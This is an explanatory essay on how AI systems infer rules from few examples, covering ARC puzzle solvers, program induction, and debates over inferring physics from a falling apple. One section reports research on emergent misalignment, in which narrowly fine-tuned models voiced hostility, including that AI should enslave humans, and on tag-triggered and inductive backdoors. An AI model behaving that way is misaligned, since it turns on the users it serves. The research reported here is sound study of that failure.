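| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | Transformed puzzles are valid; repeated passes improve an answer | About 40% |
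| Cognizant | 75 million | Grids are two-dimensional; recoloured, rotated, reflected and rescaled puzzles are valid; shared size relations hold | About 76% |

The company measured the 76% score itself, on public puzzles, and counted a puzzle as solved if either of two answers was right. The model was trained "from scratch" only in a qualified sense, because its training data included the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not the test answers. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved about 17%. These systems show that a small network can learn to solve such puzzles without internet text if its designers supply suitable assumptions and many related puzzles. Those assumptions would help little with translation, or even with a puzzle in which red always means "stop".

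### The same fact in the weights and in the prompt

Training a model on a statement of fact can be less effective than putting the statement in the prompt. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that gave a description first and then a name, along the lines of "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could complete these facts in the order it had seen 97% of the time, but when given the name and asked for the description, it was right almost 0% of the time. A language model can easily answer the reverse question if the same sentence is in the prompt.

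The direction of training may explain this. Training on this sentence makes "Uriah Hawthorne" more probable after a mention of the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, but it doesn't directly make *Abyssal Melodies* more probable after "Uriah Hawthorne". When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can find either name and retrieve the other.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods using the same information. They invented facts about nonsense words, so that pretraining couldn't help, and either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put them all in the prompt. The model answered reversed questions almost perfectly from the prompt but almost never got them right after fine-tuning on simple, isolated facts. It also did better from the prompt on several other kinds of inference.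 But fine-tuning sometimes did produce reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

The researchers also made fine-tuning generalise better by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, including reversals, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and in some tests better. As with the rotated puzzles, the added examples showed the model how the original ones should generalise.

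### When a narrow example changes everything

Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects far outside the task being trained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers. On a broader set of questions, fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

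Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce this misalignment. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code differed, so the code alone can't be the cause. Training repeatedly on 500 examples produced much less misalignment than training on 6,000. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code when the request contained a certain tag and secure code otherwise. The trained model then gave hostile answers only when the tag was present.

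Narrow examples can cause broader misalignment without changing a model's weights. Afonin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, put narrow examples of bad behaviour in the prompts of three leading models. With 64 examples, the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 2% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. With 256 examples, the rate reached 58%. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models justified the harm in about two thirds of the misaligned responses by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona.

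Training on harmless examples can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 nineteenth-century bird names that have since gone out of use. In about 60% of its answers to questions unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were living in that century, for instance by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. Training on modern bird names didn't cause this. In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identifies him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

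In Bayesian terms, these are cases of underdetermination. "Use old names for birds" and "write as someone from the nineteenth century" fit all 208 examples equally well. The lack of other topics doesn't favour the narrow rule, because the researchers chose the questions and the model learned only to produce the answers. This is weak sampling, as when the player in the number game picks the numbers. The result therefore depends on the prior. A model pretrained on old books has processed text by many nineteenth-century writers, but by hardly anyone who used old-fashioned language only for birds, so its prior favours the broad rule. The experiment with the tag fits this account too, since its secure examples ruled out the hypothesis that the assistant is malicious everywhere.

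There is some direct evidence that training also finds the broad change more easily. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, trained models on bad medical advice. To get a model that was harmful only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broadly misaligned version fitted the examples better for the same amount of change to the weights, and was more stable when the researchers disturbed its weights. This resembles a simplicity bias where "simple" means close to something the pretrained model already represents.

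*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) looked for that representation and found internal features that became more active in misaligned models. The most important one responded to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better, so it is at least part of the cause. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

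## Finding an explicit rule: proposing, testing and asking for more examples

Program induction means finding a program that reproduces the given input-output examples, in order to run it on new inputs. The program is a rule that people can read and computers can test. Fine-tuning, by contrast, stores what a model has learned in billions of weights, and nobody can simply read from them whether the rule is "use old bird names" or "write as someone from the nineteenth century".

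In the list puzzle, 5, 9 becomes 9, 5 and 3, 3, 4 becomes 4, 3, 3. Program induction could go as follows:

1. A language model reads the examples and proposes five short programs: reverse the list, swap the first and last numbers, sort from largest to smallest, move the last number to the front, and move the first number to the end.
2. A computer runs each program on both inputs.
3. It discards the fifth program, which turns 3, 3, 4 into 3, 4, 3. The other four reproduce both outputs.
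4. It ranks the four survivors, for example by length or by the probability the language model gives each one.
5. It runs the best one on the new list.

The third step catches wrong guesses without human help. The fifth avoids errors like GPT-3's failures to carry digits, because a computer follows a program exactly. But testing can't choose among the programs that pass. Given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, reversing and sorting in descending order both return 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so a vote among the four programs would pick that answer even if the right rule was swapping.

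Proposing a rule is the hardest step to do by brute force. With 20 basic operations, there are 3.2 million programs of five steps and about ten trillion of ten. Earlier systems therefore searched small languages designed for one kind of task. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes FlashFill as the best-known product of this research. This Microsoft Excel feature reformats a column of text after the user shows what the result should look like. Language models can propose programs in a general language such as Python, or rules in plain words. Yang and colleagues combined rule generation with a checking step in 2022, according to *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025).

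### Predicting the answer directly

The alternative, called transduction, is to predict the new output directly from the examples without stating a rule, as in ordinary in-context learning. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) compared the two approaches on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* (2025) describes direct prediction as better when the rule is hard to put into a formal language, and programs as better when the task needs several exact steps in a row. Completing a smudged drawing would suit direct prediction, while sorting a list and then deleting every third item would suit a program. A single puzzle can contain steps of both kinds.

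At the end of 2024, the best program-writing systems and the best direct-prediction systems each scored about 40% on their own, but they solved noticeably different puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that all the top scorers combined the two approaches. A simple way to do this is to use a program if one fits every example and to predict directly otherwise. This works because a program, unlike a direct prediction, can be tested on the examples and rejected if it fails one.

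In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a solver called AlexNot to test how far explicit rules can go without a neural network. It looks for the programs that compress a puzzle's grids best, the same preference that CompressARC relies on. It uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search towards ideas such as movement and counting.

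AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The three best entries in the 2025 competition scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, according to ARC Prize, but they were tested on private puzzles, so the comparison is only approximate. Combined with the winning entry, a neural system called NVARC, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

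Using a language model does not guarantee good proposals. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of trying to get language models to write Python programs for ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67% on another hidden set. The best current models may not fit either category. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's observation that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, writes a compact symbolic description of each ARC-AGI-3 game for its own use.

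### When the examples are sufficient

If several rules fit the examples, a model may choose the wrong one without making a mistake in reasoning. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving models enough examples to identify the rule. Its rules change or delete letters in a string depending on the letters nearby. One rule changes b to a whenever the two letters before it are "ba", so "bab" becomes "baa". Because this rule depends on only three letters at a time, the outputs for all 14 strings of up to three letters are enough to identify it if the alphabet has only a and b, and a known algorithm can do so quickly.

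In a harder setting, each function had three rules, an alphabet of four letters and a window of four. For rules that depend on the input letters, 340 strings are sufficient. Hua and colleagues gave the models twice the sufficient number and told them the alphabet, the window size and the type of function. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini and two Llama models never produced a set of rules that reproduced all the examples. The sixth model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on one of ten functions for two types of function and three of ten for the third.

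The models found some of the rules, and o3-mini recovered between 63% and 73%, but one missing or incorrect rule is enough to make the result wrong. The models had to reason in text, without a program to run their rules on the examples. Such a program would have rejected at least 70% of o3-mini's answers, and o3-mini could then have tried again. The models did worse on average when given more examples than necessary.

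These models are all from early 2025 or before. *MatheMagic* (2025) reports results for a newer model, GPT-5, on a different test, which involves inferring altered rules of mathematics from examples. GPT-5 did benefit from more examples, getting 73.3% of answers right with 8 and 87.2% with 512. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini went from 40.3% to 47.2%.

### Reasoning that leads away from the rule

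*Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were worse than other models at finding hidden rules. The study used versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game that mixed normal rules with invented ones. In chess, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. In poker, five consecutive primes might beat three of a kind. The models read short records of play and had to state the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one.

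Most models got over 90% of the normal rules right. The invented rules were harder, especially for the reasoning models. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored below 25%. The other pairs of non-reasoning and reasoning models were Grok-2 with Grok-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Max with QwQ-32B.

Jin and colleagues then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the failures into three types:

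- **Breaking the task down badly** (3% to 14% of failures, depending on the game and model). The model asks about something irrelevant.
- **Solving a step wrongly** (about 80% or more). Mostly the model does arithmetic where none belongs, for instance by treating card suits as numbers. It may also generalise from too few cases without checking, or invent a rule that nothing in the record supports.
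- **Stopping at the wrong point** (1% to 8%). The reasoning is too short or too long.

They explain the harm with a model in which each step of reasoning removes part of the remaining error and adds some new error. Suppose each step halves the squared error and then adds 1 (the figures are invented). An error of 10 falls to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. But an error of 0.5 rises to 1.25, then to about 1.6, and also approaches 2. Further reasoning therefore improves a poor first guess but can make a good one worse. Jin and colleagues also argue that there is a best length of reasoning, up to which the error falls and after which it rises. In this simple version the error never falls and then rises, so their claim requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones.

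The comparison between models is weak evidence that reasoning itself hurts performance, because the paired models differ in other ways. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size. The scoring is also strict, counting a rule as wrong if it fits the whole record but differs from the hidden one. Better evidence comes from changing how the same model reasons. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template for breaking down the task, worked examples without arithmetic and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%. The template contained instructions to list the relevant objects, propose rules and check them against new cases, a process much like the loop for program induction.

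### Short rules and bloated ones

A model that does check its rules can still pass the check in an unhelpful way. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested this with newer models on small artificial worlds. Each problem has 4 to 10 worlds, and each world has 5 to 12 objects with various properties and relations to each other. Some objects are labelled, and the model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. In everyday terms, the answer might be "people whose friends all own a cat". A computer checks the formula exactly.

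Batzoglou then generated five new worlds for each problem and compared short formulas with long ones. "Short" here means at most one symbol longer than the formula that had generated the labels. All the formulas in the last two columns had fitted every original world:

| Model | Problems solved | New worlds right, short formulas | New worlds right, long formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 97.7% | 36.8% |
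| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 88.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.1% | 84.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 17.6% | 83.6% | 53.3% |

Grok 4 returned no usable formula for a third of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 for a quarter. These count as failures, so the first column understates what the two models can do. GPT-4o solved none. GPT-5.2 relied most on long formulas, and its score falls from 43.7% to 19.5% if we exclude solutions more than 25 symbols longer than the original.

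Long formulas do worse than short ones even on the same problems, so problem difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Batzoglou compared the two on 42 problems that had both short and long solutions, leaving out any solution identical to the original formula. The short solutions were right on 86% of new worlds and the long ones on 9.9%.

A long formula can treat each world as a separate case, like the rule "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" in the number game. There are so few short formulas that one will rarely fit ten worlds by luck, so a short formula that fits is more credible. The test also favours short formulas because Batzoglou chose fairly short ones to generate the labels. If the true rule were a long list of exceptions, no short formula would fit.

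In another version of the test, the formula has to match the labels in about eight worlds and fail to match them in about two others. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of these problems. But on new worlds where the formula should match the labels, even its short solutions picked out the right objects only 5.1% of the time. Many formulas meet the conditions, so most answers counted as correct were not the hidden rule.

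### A thousand rules in ten questions

Better-chosen examples can reduce this problem. Batzoglou built the worlds in the main version one at a time, and each new world had to rule out at least one wrong formula that had fitted all the earlier ones. A learner that can ask for examples can choose them the same way.

Suppose a player of the number game considers 1,000 rules equally probable and can always find a number that about half of the remaining rules accept. Whatever the program answers, about half of the rules remain: 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough because 2^10 is 1,024. But such numbers don't always exist. If each rule accepted a single number and no two accepted the same one, each "no" would eliminate only one rule, and the player might need 999 questions.

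When some rules are more probable than others, the player should split the probability in half, not the number of rules. The expected gain from a question, in bits, is

−Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the total probability of the rules that would give the answer y. A question with two equally probable answers is worth one bit, and one with a 90% chance of "yes" is worth only 0.47. Questions with more possible answers can be worth more. In the list puzzle, asking for the output for 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 would settle the matter at once, because the four surviving programs all give different results.

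Chan and Cotterell use a language model to supply both the rules and their prior. They show it a few examples, have it write many programs, and weight each program by the probability the model gives its text. Programs that give the same outputs on a sample of inputs form a group. The algorithm then asks for the output on whichever input promises the most information and discards the programs that predicted something else. It writes new ones when too few remain, and stops once one group has more than half of the probability. If p is the prior of the right group and every answer carries at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

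(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p)), rounded down, plus 1

For p = 1/1,000 and γ = 1, this is nine, one fewer than in the number game because the algorithm stops at a majority. The number depends on how plausible the right program was initially. Unlike the number of random examples in the earlier guarantee, it doesn't grow directly as the permitted error shrinks.

They tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues with 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. The learner starts with one or ten examples and may see up to 30 in all. For comparison, the same language models worked as agents that chose their own inputs and decided for themselves when to stop. The agents could also submit two attempts for checking, while the algorithm had only one. The table gives the share of functions each method got right:

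| Model | Agent, starting with 1 example | Algorithm, starting with 1 | Agent, starting with 10 | Algorithm, starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

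Every model except Ministral did better with the algorithm than as an agent, and often needed fewer examples. Starting from one example, Qwen2.5 7B used an average of 9.0 with the algorithm and 19.5 as an agent. The guaranteed information per question was 0.70 to 0.99 bits, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 when the algorithm picked inputs at random or for variety. For a program with a prior of 1/1,000, the formula gives a maximum of 13 questions at 0.70 bits each and 29 at 0.31. Choosing questions well mostly reduced the number needed, and accuracy was about the same however the algorithm chose them. All six models are small, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

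### Noticing that the rule is still open

A system that keeps several programs that fit the examples can easily check whether the examples are sufficient by running all the programs on the new input. If they disagree, the system can ask for another example or report more than one answer. This works only if the programs are varied enough. If a language model proposed only different ways of reversing a list, the programs would all agree, and the system would have no reason to ask for another example.

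On CodeARC, Chan and Cotterell compared the prior probability of the leading group of programs with how often that group was right. For all six models, the group was right far less often than its probability implied, so the algorithm often stopped early with a wrong program. Chan and Cotterell point out that the models may be better calibrated for the programs people actually want than for those in the benchmark, but they did not test this.

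Other studies look at ambiguous questions instead of ambiguous examples. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when asked the question itself, they almost always answer without asking for clarification. Anthropic's Claude models asked for clarification most often, but even they asked less when supporting passages were added to the prompt. Examples in a prompt might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

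*AbstentionBench* (2025) counts a response to an underspecified request as appropriate if the model asks for clarification or covers more than one possibility. It reports that reasoning models fail at this kind of task. Training may help, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that rewarding models for efficient reasoning improves their performance.

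Most research on program induction assumes that the examples determine a single program, according to *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025). A system tested under that assumption gains nothing by reporting two programs and little by asking for more examples. Models seem better at recognising ambiguity when someone raises it, so a user could ask for two different rules that fit the examples and an input for which the rules give different outputs.

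## Can laws of nature be inferred from a handful of observations?

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' rule and watches a falling apple through a webcam. He claims that by the third frame it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps a less probable one than Newtonian mechanics. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

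The claim that laws of nature can be inferred from a handful of observations is the moral of a short story. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each cell. Ten years later a second grid arrives, then a third, and people come to see them as frames of a film from another universe. They have an average IQ of 140 and a decade to think about each frame. The second grid shows that objects move. The third shows how their motion changes, which forces a major revision of the theory. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

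Yudkowsky accepts that each additional bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. The ten questions that reduced 1,000 rules to one in the number game came close to this limit. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so in principle it could single out one hypothesis from 2^7,400,000 equally probable ones. The limit therefore hardly restricts anyone who wants to infer a law of physics. But most of the bits in a picture of an apple are about the apple's skin, the lighting and the noise in the camera, and Yudkowsky also notes that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The dispute is mainly about this condition, because it's unclear how many of the 7.4 million bits are correlated with gravity.

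### Measuring a fall in three frames

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, each pixel covers one millimetre, and the learner can locate the apple with a typical error of half a pixel. An apple dropped at the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second and 21.8 by the third. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three positions and Δt is the time between frames, the acceleration is

a = (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃) / Δt²

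The top of the fraction is 10.9 millimetres, and dividing it by (1/30)² gives 9.8 metres per second squared (m/s²). If the errors in the three positions are independent, they combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) × 0.5, or about 1.2 millimetres, so the result is 9.8 m/s², give or take 1.1.

With only three frames, the learner has to assume that the acceleration is constant, because some parabola or straight line fits any three positions exactly. It needs a fourth frame to test that assumption. It also can't convert pixels to metres or frames to seconds, so it can only express the acceleration as about 11 pixels per frame squared.

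At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by about one part in a billion. For the apple, the correction is about 0.00000001 m/s², a hundred million times smaller than the error from three frames.

More frames help a great deal at first. The camera takes about 14 frames while the apple falls one metre, and fitting a parabola to all of them reduces the error to about 0.017 m/s². Reducing it to one part in a billion by averaging would take around three trillion such videos, even if all the error were random. The learner would still have no evidence for general relativity, because the correction is practically constant during the fall, and Newton's theory with a very slightly heavier Earth predicts the same motion. Repeating the same observation can't settle the choice between the two theories, just as it can't settle which gauge drives the other.

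### Rival explanations of a falling apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply to Yudkowsky in 2023. titotal takes the claim to be that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as titotal partly acknowledges. But titotal argues that even a monkey with a typewriter could write down a theory, so what matters is whether the frames support it.

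In the reply, titotal concedes that a clever enough learner could conclude from two frames that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. If the apple turns slightly between the frames, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge, and some marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A third frame would suggest acceleration. After that, titotal argues, the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 shows little that the first 20 didn't.

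According to the law of gravity, masses attract each other, but the two apples in the video, dropped side by side, fall without visibly moving closer together. To a learner that doesn't know about the Earth, this looks like evidence against the law.

To show how weak the attraction is, titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which titotal rounds to 2 × 10⁻¹² and then mistakenly uses as the acceleration in m/s², without dividing by the mass of an apple. The acceleration is actually about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², over ten times titotal's figure. With no other forces, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not 0.1, and the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days. The conclusion still holds, since 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of the two millimetres that two pixels cover. By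 titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force of attraction. Averaging over many videos might not help either, because air flowing around two apples could push them together slightly, just as gravity would.

Several other explanations fit the video at least as well as attraction between masses:

- The camera is on a spaceship that accelerates upwards.
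- The ground pulls on everything with a constant force.
- Objects have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects simply accelerate downwards unless something stops them.

None of these explanations requires anything large outside the picture. Newton's requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. A learner that accepted Newton's explanation still would not know how the force depends on distance. Over one metre of height, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law, and both changes are too small for a webcam to detect.

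Physicists answered such questions with experiments that isolate one variable at a time. To measure the gravitational attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The early evidence for general relativity came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, an early estimate), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Footage of an apple does not contain this information unless it also shows the relevant part of the sky.

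### Whether the right law is simple enough to guess

Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim reply that a learner need not treat Newton's theory as the default. People find it simpler partly because they learn it first. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and a mind as familiar with curved spaces as people are with flat ones might find them as natural as Newton's. On this view, the learner could favour general relativity because it is simple, as in Solomonoff's method, even without evidence that distinguishes it from Newton's theory.

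Whether or not general relativity is simple in this sense, seeing the apple does little to change how probable it is relative to Newton's theory. If general relativity took 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory in the learner's language (an invented figure), it would start out about a million times less probable. It would remain so after the three frames, because both theories predict the same frames. If it were 20 bits shorter instead, it would start and remain about a million times more probable.

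A simplicity prior also has to cover more than the law itself. To predict pixels, a hypothesis needs bridge rules, which connect the law to the picture. These include the facts that there is a camera with a lens and that it stands on a large planet with apples. All this takes far more bits to describe than any law of gravity. The learner may therefore prefer a hypothesis with a cruder law and simpler bridge rules, such as one in which a red patch moves down the screen a little faster in every frame.

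One defender guessed that the bridge rules might fit into a megabyte, or eight million bits. The small webcam frame has only 7.4 million bits, so a program that stored the frame would be shorter than one that contained the physics. Three frames have three times as many bits, but they mostly repeat each other, so a compressed copy would be much smaller. A long description is useful only if it shortens the data by more than its own length, as in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with compressed labels. A few frames leave little to shorten, though hours of varied video might be enough.

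A more interesting argument for the claim is that real apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. A learner that could work out which simple laws permit apples might therefore learn more from the fact that an apple exists than from how it falls. This is correct in principle, but the learner would have to be certain that the apple was real. The two pictures in titotal's reply were computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's law nor general relativity.

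Inventing a hypothesis is different from having grounds to believe it. Inventing one takes no observations, since a program that lists every short theory will eventually list general relativity. Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein had a use for it. Read literally, Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible for a mind with enough computing power, though seeing the apple would help little. Grounds for belief have to come from observations that rival theories predict differently, and titotal is right that three frames contain none. Einstein had such observations to support the steps that led him towards general relativity, including measurements of electricity, magnetism and the speed of light.

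### A file from imaginary aliens

In 2022, readers of LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky's story circulated, tested a small part of it. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave them a binary file, supposedly picked up by NASA, and two weeks to find a short program that would generate it, working together if they wished. The organiser wanted to know whether minds with limited computing power could do anything like what the people in the story do.

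They needed two days. One participant tried reading every eight bytes as a floating-point number, the standard way for computers to store fractions, and found that all 2,095 numbers lay between −4 and 4.2. The first ones looked tidy, beginning with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and 0.65. Others noticed that some numbers were half of an earlier one, and that many came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. Another participant then put the rule together. The program works through its own list from the beginning, looking at two numbers x and y at a time:

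1. If either of them is above 2 or below −2, it adds x/2 to the end of the list and moves on by one number.
2. Otherwise, it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end and moves on by two.

Starting from 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, this reproduced the whole file exactly.

In the alien message contest, a community of people found an exact law from a single file of about 17 kilobytes. But the organiser concluded in *Alien Message Contest Solution* that the puzzle had been too easy. The file used a standard human encoding and contained every number the program had produced, whereas real observations are usually a few measurements of a much larger system. If the apple video were like this file, it would list the position of every atom. The organiser also suspected that the alien backstory gave many participants a wrong prior, which led them to reject the floating-point explanation despite the evidence for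 it.

Because readers had solved the contest so quickly, the forum post *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* set a much harder puzzle. The program that generated the new file was about as short as the old one and used only basic operations on whole numbers, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. The puzzle's author expected nobody to solve it and set it partly to show how hard it is for people to find even fairly simple programs. By May 2024, nobody had posted a solution in the comments.

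The two programs were about equally simple, so the difference came from how much of each program's calculation was visible in its output. In the first file, each number was a simple function of one or two earlier numbers, so participants could find and confirm one relation at a time. If a program does a long calculation between outputs, a nearly correct guess may look no better than a completely wrong one. The apple example has the same problem, because a great deal of physics and optics lies between the law of gravity and the colour of a pixel.

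### Recovering gravity from the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) also tried to infer laws from real astronomical data. They used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), with one reading every half hour, or over half a million snapshots.

The method has two stages. First, a neural network learns to predict how each body accelerates. It calculates a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies from their relative position, and learns one number for each body that serves as its mass. Next, a search program looks for a short formula that gives the same forces as the network. The program tested over a hundred million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravity.

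The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. Most of the estimates that stayed inaccurate were for bodies that hardly affect any others. Venus, for example, has no moon, and its path around the Sun doesn't depend on its mass, so the data contain almost no information about its mass.

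Lemos and colleagues say openly that they built in many assumptions. They designed the network around Newton's second law (acceleration is force divided by mass), his third law (two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions), and the assumption that only relative positions matter. They taught it that direction in space doesn't matter by training it on randomly rotated copies of the solar system. They also gave it distances on a logarithmic scale and had the search favour simple formulas. The system still had to find how the force depends on two masses and a distance. The researchers write that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions.

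The planetary positions weren't raw observations either, because NASA calculates them by fitting a model of gravity to measurements. An earlier experiment, *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), used calculated positions too. It recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars with the equation-finding program AI Feynman from the Rudolphine tables, which Johannes Kepler had computed using his own elliptical orbits. In some runs, the researchers also transformed the angles beforehand or limited the search to orbital equations.

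### Predicting orbits without the law

A network with none of this built in may predict orbits very well without learning the law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). On new solar systems, its predictions of the next position accounted for over 99.99% of the variation.

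They then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. A learner that understood orbits in Newton's terms would have needed little more, but the model's predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all.

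The examples were sufficient. A very simple method, which looks up the two most similar known cases, led to the correct law in all five samples when it was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The failure must therefore have come from the transformer's inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for separate situations. They found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to report the position of the pieces, these models often reported a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one, so they had retained the information needed to predict the next move.

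Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". Most of the predictions for the other 440 were poor. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force is k/r², where r is the distance and k is a constant. A physicist who thought of gravity could have worked out k from one of the ten values and used the other nine as a check. The models had learned Newton's law in pretraining, so they apparently failed either to identify that it applied or to carry out the calculation. The test covered only five solar systems and the models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

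*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the transformer's failure to specific design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the network had to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't represent distances accurately can't represent a force that depends on them. In smaller experiments, when the number of bins doubled, the network needed a little more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map of positions.

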